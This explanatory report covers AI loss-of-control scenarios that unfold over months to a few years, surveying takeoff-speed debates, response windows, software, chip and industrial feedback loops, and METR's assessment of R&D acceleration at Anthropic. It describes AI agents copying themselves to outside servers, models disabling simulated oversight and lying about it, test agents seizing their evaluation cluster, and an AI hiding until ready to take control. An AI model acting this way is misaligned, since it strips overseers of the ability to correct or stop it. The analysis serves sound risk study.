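# AI Loss-of-Control Scenarios That Unfold Over Months to a Few Years

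## What a loss of control over months or years means

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have described several ways humans could lose control of it, and in one group of scenarios the loss takes between a few months and a few years. For example, a company might find that the AI agents it uses for programming have copied themselves to computers outside the firm. The company publishes the finding and tightens its security, and newspapers cover the story for a week. Over the following year, a government opens an inquiry, a rival company releases a stronger system, and banks, factories and ministries hand more of their work to such systems because they cost less than staff and make fewer mistakes. Some officials propose a halt, and others answer that foreign competitors would not halt. By the time a majority favours a halt, AI systems run the networks through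 which the order would have to pass, and they do not carry it out.

No loss of control like this has happened, and experts disagree about whether it could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), an assessment by a large international group of experts, calls such scenarios hypothesised. Some specialists consider them implausible, while others take seriously the possibility of outcomes as severe as human extinction. The report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would let them escape control.

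### The basic terms

In this report, *loss of control* means a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that make the most consequential decisions. No definition is generally accepted. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a policy practitioner called the term "poorly defined to date". People apply it to anything from a chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown.

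Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two most widely backed definitions and found that they differ on whether loss of control is still in the future. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording arguably covers a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions. The 2025 edition of the international assessment required "no clear path to regaining control", a condition that no product then on the market seemed likely to meet.

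In the 2026 edition, a scenario counts as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on the distinction between the two. If recovery is possible but extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the AI system and then neutralise it. If recovery is impossible, only precautions taken beforehand could have helped. The definition of loss of control above matches the second case, but the first also matters because a response could still work.

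An *AI takeover* is a loss of control in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens, against human wishes. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026 that in a takeover AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today. He said a person who tried to stop them would have about as much effect as one person trying to stop the US military. Humans could also lose control without a takeover, if they relied on AI so heavily that they stopped supervising it, or if many AI systems interacted faster than any supervisor could follow.

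A takeover requires the systems to be *misaligned*, meaning their goals differ from those their developers or users intended. A misaligned system might give false information, hide its actions or resist being switched off, because each of these would help it keep pursuing its goals.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which AI systems begin to do the research that produces better AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* graphs three possibilities. In the first, past progress does not speed up future progress and there is no takeoff. In the second, early systems help researchers a little and later ones do most of the work, so the last stages take far less time than the first. The third shows a sudden jump. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also classifies takeoffs by length, as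 slow, moderate or fast.

The *point of no return* is the moment after which no human decision can restore control, whether or not anyone notices it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that people should plan around this moment, and that it could come years before any AI system visibly governs. He was writing for people choosing careers in AI safety, for whom a plan that produces results only after the point of no return is worth nothing. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who likewise held that the time when somebody can still act is what matters, and that the catastrophe itself may come much later.

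### Between the overnight takeover and the slow erosion

Two older templates shape most discussion of the subject. In the first, a single AI system improves itself over hours or days, a process informally called FOOM. It gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, and takes over before anyone outside the laboratory understands what is happening. In the second, human influence declines gradually over years or decades, with no sudden takeover, as AI systems take on more of the work and more of the decisions.

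In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding hypotheses decisive and accumulative. In her accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops another slow version. Gruetzemacher summarises it as people depending on AI for so long that they lose the skills to live without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off. The paper also cites Bostrom's 2002 remark that a decline of this sort might take a relatively long time, but that near-term choices might still decide whether humanity ends up on the path towards it.

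In a loss of control with an *intermediate tempo*, between the fast and slow templates, months to a few years pass from the first recognisable warning to the point of no return. Society has time to change, as in the slow template, but the final stage may still be abrupt, as in the fast one. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* with three specialists on loss of control, the interviewer quotes Hemingway's line about how a man goes bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." Which part of a loss of control is gradual and which is sudden depends on what is being timed.

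### Three clocks

The length of a loss of control could mean any of three intervals. The takeoff clock runs from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. The response window runs from the first recognisable warning to the point of no return. What might be called the catastrophe clock runs from the point of no return to harm that everybody can see. The invented timeline below contains all three. Its dates are arbitrary and are not forecasts.

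| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2031 | A company discloses that its AI agents copied themselves to outside servers. Officials and the press recognise this as a warning. |
| January 2032 | An AI system matches competent professionals at most office and research work. |
| April 2032 | Its successor far outperforms the best humans at nearly all such work. |
| September 2032 | AI systems run so much of communications, finance and military supply that no shutdown order could succeed. Nobody notices. |
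| September 2037 | The systems cut electricity and food deliveries to whole regions, and people find that they cannot make them resume. |

The takeoff lasts three months, from January to April 2032. The response window lasts eighteen months, from March 2031 to September 2032, so it opens before the takeoff begins. Five more years pass before the harm is plain. The scenario is fast if judged only by the abilities of AI systems and slow if judged by visible damage. A small change to the plot can also alter one of these periods without affecting the others. If the company had kept the escape secret and the first recognised warning had come in August 2032, the response window would have shrunk from eighteen months to one, but the takeoff would still have taken three months and the harm would still have taken five years to appear.

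The speed of an AI takeoff is easy to confuse with the speed of a catastrophe because people call both "fast" or "slow." Takeoff speed is how quickly AI systems become more capable, and catastrophe speed is how quickly the consequences reach people. Kokotajlo gives examples in which the two differ. In one, a highly capable system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it, and other groups will soon build and release their own. The conquest that follows might take years, but its outcome is already settled. In another, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In that case, the point of no return comes without a takeoff.

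When a takeover might happen is a separate question from how quickly it would unfold. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years, but that estimate does not indicate how much warning there would be. He describes such figures as subjective and says he has no quantitative model behind them. They also vary slightly. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he spoke of meaningful risk within six to 12 months in his first lecture and "six to 18 months" in his second.

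### The response window and its rough edges

Of the three intervals, the response window defines an intermediate tempo, because it is the only one in which people have evidence of the danger and can still act on it. Writers on the subject seldom measure it directly. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged only 12 concrete enough to plot on a graph. The graph's axes are severity and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has started. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) does include speed among its dimensions, but gives a single range from instantaneous to years.

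The window has no sharp beginning or end. When it opens depends on who has to recognise the warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, and Level 0 means that nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control in research, testing or production. On a strict reading, Level 0 has already passed, because Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. The window has been open for some time if such experiments count as warnings, but it may not have opened yet if only an event that alarms governments counts.

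One possible start date for the window is July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the cluster that was running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim at full control. Someone who accepts his reading could date the window from that month, but someone who sees the episode as a security failure in a badly contained test would not.

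The end of the window is also blurred because, as Kokotajlo concedes, influence over the future might fade over several years, and the fading may have begun long ago. Arguably, the gradual fading is then the real process and the "point" only approximates it. How much this matters depends on how long the fading takes relative to the window. If the last real chance to act disappears over a few weeks, eighteen months is still a useful measure of the window. If it disappears over five years, the window has no definite length, and the scenario is closer to slow erosion than to an intermediate case.

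The lower limit of "months to a few years" depends on the institutions involved. Gruetzemacher points out that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than human decision cycles. A government can't use a window shorter than the time it needs to reach and carry out a decision, even if that window lasts months. A company that can stop a training run in an afternoon can act within a window that is too short for a parliament.

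### What happens only when there is time for it

A loss of control over months or years leaves time for events that the overnight story omits, such as partial warnings, which alarm some people but are too weak to convince the rest. A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. Christiano used the phrase for the surge of mathematical results that AI systems produced in October 2026, which in his view surpassed the previous decade's advances. The results hurt nobody, but they alarmed him because AI research resembles mathematics and could see a similar surge. People who do not share that premise could see the same results as just good mathematics.

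*Lead time*, the number of months by which a leading developer or state is ahead of its nearest rival, also matters more when a loss of control takes months or a few years than when it takes days or decades. In a takeover that lasts two days, a lead of one month is as good as a lead of ten years, because the rival has no time to respond. Over several decades, a six-month lead hardly matters. In the invented timeline, a leader six months ahead who stops work in March 2031 is level with its rival by September. Twelve months of the window then remain, and the rival may not stop. Theft could also remove the lead. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports Christiano's argument that if China stole a leading system in the middle of a takeoff, the American laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

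People would also have time to dispute the response. Stix and colleagues expect that without an agreed definition of loss of control, officials may miss early warnings, or raise alarms over minor failures and so teach the public to ignore the subject. The harm a response could cause adds to the dispute. For the most severe incidents, Gruetzemacher's list of measures includes shutting down electricity supply and accepting catastrophic collateral damage, and few leaders would do either on disputed evidence.

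In another of Kokotajlo's examples, many weak and narrow AI systems spread through business while their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for aligning them. So much money depends on the systems that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. Production Web, a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch in which automated industries outgrow human oversight, starts from similar pressures. A halt becomes more disruptive with each month of argument. In the invented timeline, withdrawing the company's agents in March 2031 would have delayed a product, but by August 2032 it would have stopped payments, freight and military supply.

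## How the middle case emerged from the takeoff debate

For years, writers on AI risk sorted takeoffs into fast and slow, and few gave much thought to cases in between. But the timescales they had in mind overlapped. They mostly disagreed about whether a single AI system or project could get so far ahead that nobody else could respond.

### The 2008 debate over a single leap

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the point in a series of blog posts. Both expected machine intelligence to bring almost unprecedented change and risk, probably within a century. Hanson thought they disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

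Hanson reasoned from the history of growth. Growth rates had held steady for very long periods and then jumped with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and he expected another such jump. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Hanson wrote that the next transition would take "a few years at most", after which the economy would double every week to every month. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the old pattern would break. Hanson was the gradualist in this debate, yet he forecast a complete change in the world economy within a few years.

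Hanson doubted a single leap mainly because innovations leak to rivals. His example was software copies of human brains, which he called bots and expected to arrive before hand-coded AI. Once one project had a working bot, even a very expensive one, investors would put large sums into its rivals, and he doubted the leader could stay much more than a year ahead. Regulators would then need months or years to approve the bots, and firms would need time to reorganise around them. The leader might become very rich, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson did not think the leader could take over. In his view, humans got so far ahead of other animals because the animals could not copy human inventions. Farmers and industrialists gained far smaller leads because they could copy each other.

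Carl Shulman, another participant, thought a year might be plenty. He argued that a project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, all with the same aims. A state that controlled much of the world's computing hardware could have such copies work on military technology and extend its control over the rest of the planet. Hanson answered that twins quarrel and ideologues split into factions, so early copies would probably not stay united. He admitted he could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running such a project.

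Yudkowsky distrusted the growth record because human brains had produced all the recent part of it. Evolution had built brains and brains had built science, but science had not yet redesigned the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not be limited by a fixed design. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he compared the change to reinvesting the returns on a bond. With a constant investment, the total *y* grows in a straight line, *y = mt*. If the returns are reinvested, the rate of growth is proportional to the total, *dy/dt = my*, so growth is exponential. He expected AI progress either to peter out or to go FOOM once AI began improving itself. A gradual rise would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", a narrow possibility he called the soft takeoff keyhole.

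Yudkowsky also described ways a slow system might suddenly speed up. An AI that calculates it needs fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind might break into poorly defended computers across the internet and run the same algorithms on thousands of times more hardware. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which can go from harmless to critical just because someone adds more uranium.

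A reader of the post found a weakness in the keyhole, an early argument against an intermediate tempo. The equation works for any value of *m* and does not single one out. A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, which take three months at nine days each and three years at about 110 days each. A takeoff of months to a few years therefore needs a doubling time within a twelvefold range. Landing in that range is unlikely if the doubling time could be anything from a second to a millennium, but much more likely if AI progress starts at a human pace. Another reader argued that it would, because people would do the early work on the system and build its parts. Yudkowsky replied to the sceptics that he could estimate the size of a keyhole without predicting the exact path towards it.

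Yudkowsky did not insist on a fast takeoff, however. When Hanson described him as expecting an AI to go from insignificance to world domination in a week or so, he answered that it might take some number of years to bring an AI up to the critical point. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, his list of positions from December 2008, he added that a FOOM lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson's transition and Yudkowsky's takeoff could thus be equally long. They disagreed over whether many competitors would have advanced AI during those years, as Hanson expected, or one system would outrun the rest, as Yudkowsky expected.

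### Bostrom's three speeds

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the middle case a separate class. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff of three weeks does not clearly fit any of them. All three classes measure the time from the start of takeoff to its end, and critics have complained that both points are vague. Bostrom calls the end point "superintelligence", which sometimes means a system that greatly outperforms individual humans in nearly every field. At other times it means a system far beyond humanity's combined intellect, which could arrive long after the first kind.

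*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out the formula behind his forecast:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles and difficulty halves, progress runs four times as fast. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI neared human level, because success would attract money and researchers. It would rise much faster after what he called the crossover, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Difficulty might fall at the same time if developers found one last missing insight, bought much more hardware, or let the system read everything on the internet.

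Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, and he did not rule out a slow one. His reasoning favours a fast takeoff over a moderate one, because nearly every change he expected would shorten the transition. For a takeoff to last months or years, something has to slow the system's self-improvement. Improvements might get harder to find about as quickly as the system gets better at finding them, or the system might have to wait for factories to make more chips. Bostrom expected a moderate takeoff to bring political turbulence.

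The guide's author was not persuaded and thought the case was weakest on the period before the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement only slightly sooner. Most projects depend on the outside world for nearly all their inputs, and extra funding alone does not change that. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, separately objected that faster thinking would soon be held up by slower processes elsewhere.

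Another criticism, in the discussion under the guide, was that if reading the internet and buying hardware are such easy gains, developers will have used them up before an AI reaches human level. This has held up well, since companies later trained large language models on much of the internet while those models were still far below human level at most work. That removes one possible cause of a leap within days and makes a moderate takeoff look more plausible than it did in 2014. The criticism does not address the feedback loop after the crossover.

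### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

Hanson's version of gradualism lost ground as machine learning outpaced brain copying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as the next to carry "the gradualist torch". In the 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano revised some of Hanson's arguments and added others. He defined a takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and as fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

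This rule specifies an order and sets no minimum length for the takeoff. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in a little over two decades. Doubling it in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year. The invented paths below all start from an output of 100, with growth spread evenly within each year. Figures in brackets show year-end output.

| Year | Path A | Path B | Path C |
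|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10% (110) | +3% (103) | +3% (103) |
| 2 | +15% (127) | +3% (106) | +3% (106) |
| 3 | +22% (154) | +3% (109) | +3% (109) |
| 4 | +30% (201) | +84% (201) | +3% (113) |
| 5 | +100% (401) | +100% (402) | +100% (225) |
| Christiano's label | slow | slow | fast |

On Path A, growth is already extraordinary in the first year, but the economy takes five years to reach its first one-year doubling. Bostrom's classification would make a takeoff of that length moderate. On Path B, nothing unusual happens for three years, and then the economy grows by 84% in one year and 100% in the next. This still passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because output doubles over the first four years. Yet a takeover in the fifth year would come less than two years after the first sign in the growth figures.

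Christiano used the word "slow" to make a point about the world before decisive AI systems arrive. He thought somewhat weaker systems would already be transforming the economy, so the decisive ones would not arrive in a world like ours. But a reader who met the phrase "slow takeoff" without his definition could easily think it meant a takeoff lasting decades.

Output is also an awkward measure of control. The essay on Astral Codex Ten jokes that the GDP framing works well enough if someone can put a dollar value on what AIs make for themselves after wiping out humanity. If AI systems gained control of armies or communications without first raising output much, growth figures would not reflect this until afterwards.

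### Seven scenarios and two speeds

In 2021, two researchers, Clarke and Martin, compared seven existing AI takeover stories and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what goals the systems have, including why those goals are wrong. In *outer misalignment*, the system learns a bad target that its developers trained it towards. In *inner misalignment*, it picks up some other goal during training.

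The "brain in a box" is the overnight takeover familiar from Bostrom's book. Christiano wrote the two parts of *What Failure Looks Like* and *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*. Critch wrote *Flash Economy* and *Production Web*, and Kokotajlo described a soft takeoff that ends in a decisive strategic advantage.

| Scenario | AI progress | Who takes over | What is wrong with the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
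| Brain in a box | fast | one system | outer or inner misalignment |
| *Flash Economy* | fast | several systems | outer: maximise production |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 | slow | many systems | outer: crude measures of success |
| *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* | slow | many systems | outer: look good to human judges |
| *Production Web* | slow | many systems | outer: maximise output |
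| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2 | slow | many systems | inner: influence-seeking goals |
| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage | slow | one system | outer or inner misalignment |

Clarke and Martin followed Critch in dividing the stories into fast and slow, but *Flash Economy* fits neither group well. In it, several systems become superintelligent over several months after one breakthrough. The jump is sudden enough to put the story in the fast group, but the breakthrough has time to spread, so no single system wins. Opposition becomes futile only in the second year. Bostrom would have called a takeoff of several months moderate, a class Clarke and Martin did not have. They noted that *Production Web* could be read as a slower version of the same story, with more opportunity for regulation or better alignment work.

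The slow group has the opposite problem. Its label refers to steady technical progress, yet part 2 of *What Failure Looks Like* ends abruptly. AI systems spread gradually through the economy until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. Martin, with Clarke's help, pointed out in a follow-up that fast and slow stories also need different explanations. A writer who gives people several years to respond has to explain why they kept installing dangerous systems, while a writer who assumes an overnight leap does not have to explain why nobody stopped it. Intermediate stories need less extreme versions of both assumptions, with quick progress and a response that is too slow or too weak.

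Kokotajlo's soft-takeoff story reopened the question that had divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. If advanced AI makes technology advance a hundred times faster, a developer one year ahead might hold the equivalent of a century's lead today, enough to overpower everybody. But if copying, trade and leaks also speed up a hundredfold, getting one year ahead becomes as hard as getting a century ahead is now. Clarke and Martin expected the truth to lie in between because they thought AI would speed up research more than the sharing of its results, which still depends on human institutions. On that view, a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely, though they could not say by how much.

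They also cited a survey of leading AI safety and governance researchers by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. It asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average they gave 16% to the superintelligence scenario, 18% to part 1 of *What Failure Looks Like*, 16% to part 2, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to other causes. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The two gradual scenarios together received about twice as much as the overnight one. These are the opinions of a specialised group from around 2021, conditional on disaster, and they give little information about duration. The survey did not name *Flash Economy* among its scenarios.

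### Davidson's numbers, and what still divides the two sides

In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how long a continuous takeoff would last. His compute-centric model assumes that developers could reach human-level AI by applying enough computing power to roughly the existing methods, and that better algorithms reduce the amount they need. Spending grows, chips and algorithms improve, and AI gradually takes over the research on both, so progress accelerates without any sudden breakthrough. In his central estimate, AI goes from being able to do about 20% of cognitive work to all of it in roughly three years, and systems well beyond human ability follow within about another year.

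Given this estimate, a reader could accept Christiano's claim that progress would be continuous and still expect the whole transition to fit within four years. Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, helped work out what such a transition might involve. In this scenario, people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants, different groups of AI systems acquire conflicting interests, and the balance of power shifts without any single moment when the machines rebel. Developments that might otherwise take centuries happen in three or four years.

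Nobody has measured the most important inputs to Davidson's figure. The computing power needed to automate all cognitive work is a guess, and so is the rate at which research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The model also covers only the length of the takeoff and gives no date for a loss of control. Its modest contribution is to show that steady assumptions can produce a takeoff of a few years, without a secret breakthrough or a single exceptionally intelligent machine.

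The old opponents now disagree much less about duration. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has long held the fast-takeoff view. One summary of its position is that general-purpose AI will either destroy the world or save it within five years of its development. Path A above and Davidson's central estimate would both fit within that period. The old opponents still disagree about what will exist before the decisive system. Yudkowsky expected a jump around the time an AI became able to do AI research itself. Christiano expects systems nearly as capable to be in use already, and Hanson doubts that advanced AI will arrive as a distinct product at all.

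This dispute matters more for the response window than the length of the takeoff does. If slightly weaker systems are already in use in companies and ministries, people can see some of their failures and have a chance to act. But even a fairly long takeoff may not help if the decisive system comes as a jump in capability. In the discussion under *Hard Takeoff*, one participant did not expect humans to be able to react even if a takeoff lasted six months, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to take control.

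## Feedback loops that set the pace

The length of a takeoff depends on how long AI systems need for each round of improvement and whether the rounds get shorter or longer. The whole change could fit into a day if a round took minutes, but it would spread over decades if rounds took years or kept getting longer. A takeoff of months to a few years needs rounds of weeks or months that do not lengthen much. Such rounds could occur in AI software, in the chips that run it, or in the factories and machines that the rest of the economy depends on.

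### The software loop

In the *software feedback loop*, AI systems improve the algorithms that produce the next AI systems. Better algorithms make each system more capable and let a company run more copies on the same chips. Those copies then look for further improvements. Because this loop needs no new factories or power stations, it could speed up while the rest of the economy looks much as before.

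In one cycle, researchers, human or AI, test an idea in small experiments, use it in a training run, check the resulting model and put it to work on the next round. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models at the AI company Anthropic whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. Companies overlap their training runs, so a model may take much longer than a month to make, but Anthropic's staff were still getting a stronger assistant every month or two.

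A takeoff of hours would have to skip most of these steps. The AI system would need to find large improvements that don't require a new training run, or get hold of far more computers, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that breaks into machines across the internet.

Two things slow the software loop. Improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, and experiments take up chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

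### How the doublings add up

Researchers describe the first of these brakes with a single number, *r*. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *R* be all the research anyone has done on it so far. Then, in suitable units:

*S = R^r*

*r* is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple to make software twice as good.

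Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research goes twice as fast when software is twice as good. To double *S*, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI systems doing it work twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

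*2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)*

With *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes about 0.89 times as long. If the first takes 4 months, the next takes about 3.6 and the one after that about 3.2. Because each doubling takes a constant fraction *q* of the time the last one took, the infinite series adds up to a finite time, the length of the first doubling divided by (1 − *q*). For *r* = 1.2, this is 4 ÷ 0.109, or about 37 months. For *r* = 2, *q* is 0.707 and the total is about 14 months. The first doubling takes 4 months in every row below.

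| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together | Whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 months | 1 month | 5 days | 13 months | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.5 months | 1.4 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months | never ends |
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 13 months | 58 months | 18 years | never ends |

With *r* = 0.7, ten doublings take 18 years, because each takes a third longer than the last. With *r* = 1.2, they take about two years. A fairly small difference in how quickly new ideas become harder to find therefore determines whether a takeoff lasts a few years or decades.

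The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because the total time is proportional to it. If the first doubling took a year, the series with *r* = 1.2 would last about nine years. Even with *r* = 2, the first doubling would have to take about seven hours for the whole series to fit into one day.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no ceiling, so its totals include infinitely many doublings. That is impossible, because some set of algorithms must be the best that a given chip can run. A distant ceiling changes the timing very little. If it were a millionfold above the starting point, about 20 doublings away, the series with *r* = 1.2 would reach it in 33 months. A ceiling only five doublings away would end the process after 16 months with software 32 times better, which might or might not be enough for a dangerous system.

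Training runs also limit how short each doubling can be, and the five-day doubling in the first row of the table is hard to reconcile with runs that last weeks. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first ten with *r* = 2 would take 16 months instead of 13.

The assumption about computing power makes a much bigger difference. The formula assumes that AI researchers' output depends only on their number and quality, but they also need chips for experiments. If doubling the software level raises the speed of research by a factor of only 2^a, with *a* below 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. Doublings then get shorter only if *r* times *a* is more than 1. With *a* at 0.5 and *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. With *r* at 2, they all take the same time. People who expect a software takeoff reply that better algorithms also reduce the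 computing power experiments need, and that researchers with more time to think can choose their experiments better.

Researchers can't observe *r* directly, so they infer it from how quickly algorithms improved as companies and universities put more people and money into them. Both the progress and the investment are hard to measure. Davidson, by then at the research organisation Forethought, and Tom Houlden estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The range includes values well below 1, at which the loop would die away.

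They also estimated that software would improve 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, at the moment when AI could do all AI research. This speed-up determines how long the first doubling takes. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. An eightfold speed-up would cut that to one month, and with *r* = 1.2 the whole series of doublings would take about nine months.

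Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Both estimates allow for a ceiling and for uncertainty in each input. They also assume that AI has already automated all AI research, but Davidson and Houlden give no date for that.

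### Chips

In the chip loop, AI systems design better chips and find better ways to make them. The new chips run more AI systems, which work on the next design. Each cycle takes much longer than a cycle of the software loop. An advanced processor takes a year or more to design, and a silicon wafer then spends about three months in the plant. Workers then package the chips and install them in data centres.

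Speeding up chip design alone would have a limited effect, because testing and production would take as long as before. In an invented example, a new generation of chips takes 24 months: 12 to design, 6 to test and correct the first samples, and 6 to bring production up to volume. If AI made design ten times faster, the generation would still take about 13 months, and if design took no time, it would take 12.

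Making many more chips is slower still, because it takes new plants. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Such plants need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

The chip loop is slow, but it can keep a weak software loop going. In the table's *r* = 0.7 row, ten doublings of software took 18 years on a fixed stock of chips. If computing power instead doubled every year, and research sped up in proportion, software would settle into doubling about every five months, and ten doublings would take a little over four years. So even people who think *r* is below 1 could expect a transition within a few years, if companies can keep adding chips at that rate.

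### Robots that build factories

In the industrial loop, robots build the factories, mines and power stations that make more robots. One cycle is the time this industry takes to produce a copy of itself. Suppose that machinery worth $10 billion produces $5 billion worth of new machinery a year, all of which is put into production. The stock then grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. If every new plant takes an extra year to build, growth falls to about 37% a year and doubling takes about 2.2 years. The world economy now takes a little over two decades to double.

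Robots cannot yet run such an industry without people, who still do most of the construction, mining and repair. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar say AI systems would likely first raise human workers' output by directing them, and robots would take over the work later. They expect the first factories that need no human labour to double in number in roughly a year, with later doublings coming faster. Ore, energy, land and building permits could slow this growth.

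People outside the companies would almost certainly notice the industrial loop, because it would require construction at many sites. A software loop could run for months inside a few data centres, known only to the company's staff and those it chose to tell. If the software loop came first, the most visible evidence of rapid change would appear after the time when it would have been most useful.

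### METR's findings inside Anthropic

AI companies hold the best evidence about the software loop. In 2026 Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine some of its evidence. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how fast the company's models were improving, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything would soon hold it back. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

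METR's team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, estimates of how far algorithms had improved, staff surveys and records of how much code AI was writing. They also held about 15 interviews, which left out especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld some information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long commentary, thezvi notes that the team had not expected to find much acceleration. They thought the software loop would be slowed by its dependence on computing power and by new ideas becoming harder to find.

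Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them. For a more exact figure, they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

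Equal increases in the index represent equal numbers of doublings, so this is a change in the speed of growth that was already exponential. If the length of the tasks that models could complete had been doubling every four months, a doubled pace would mean doubling every two months.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

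The 80% applies to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not to all of its progress. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the difference, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the true new pace is only 1.3, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.2.

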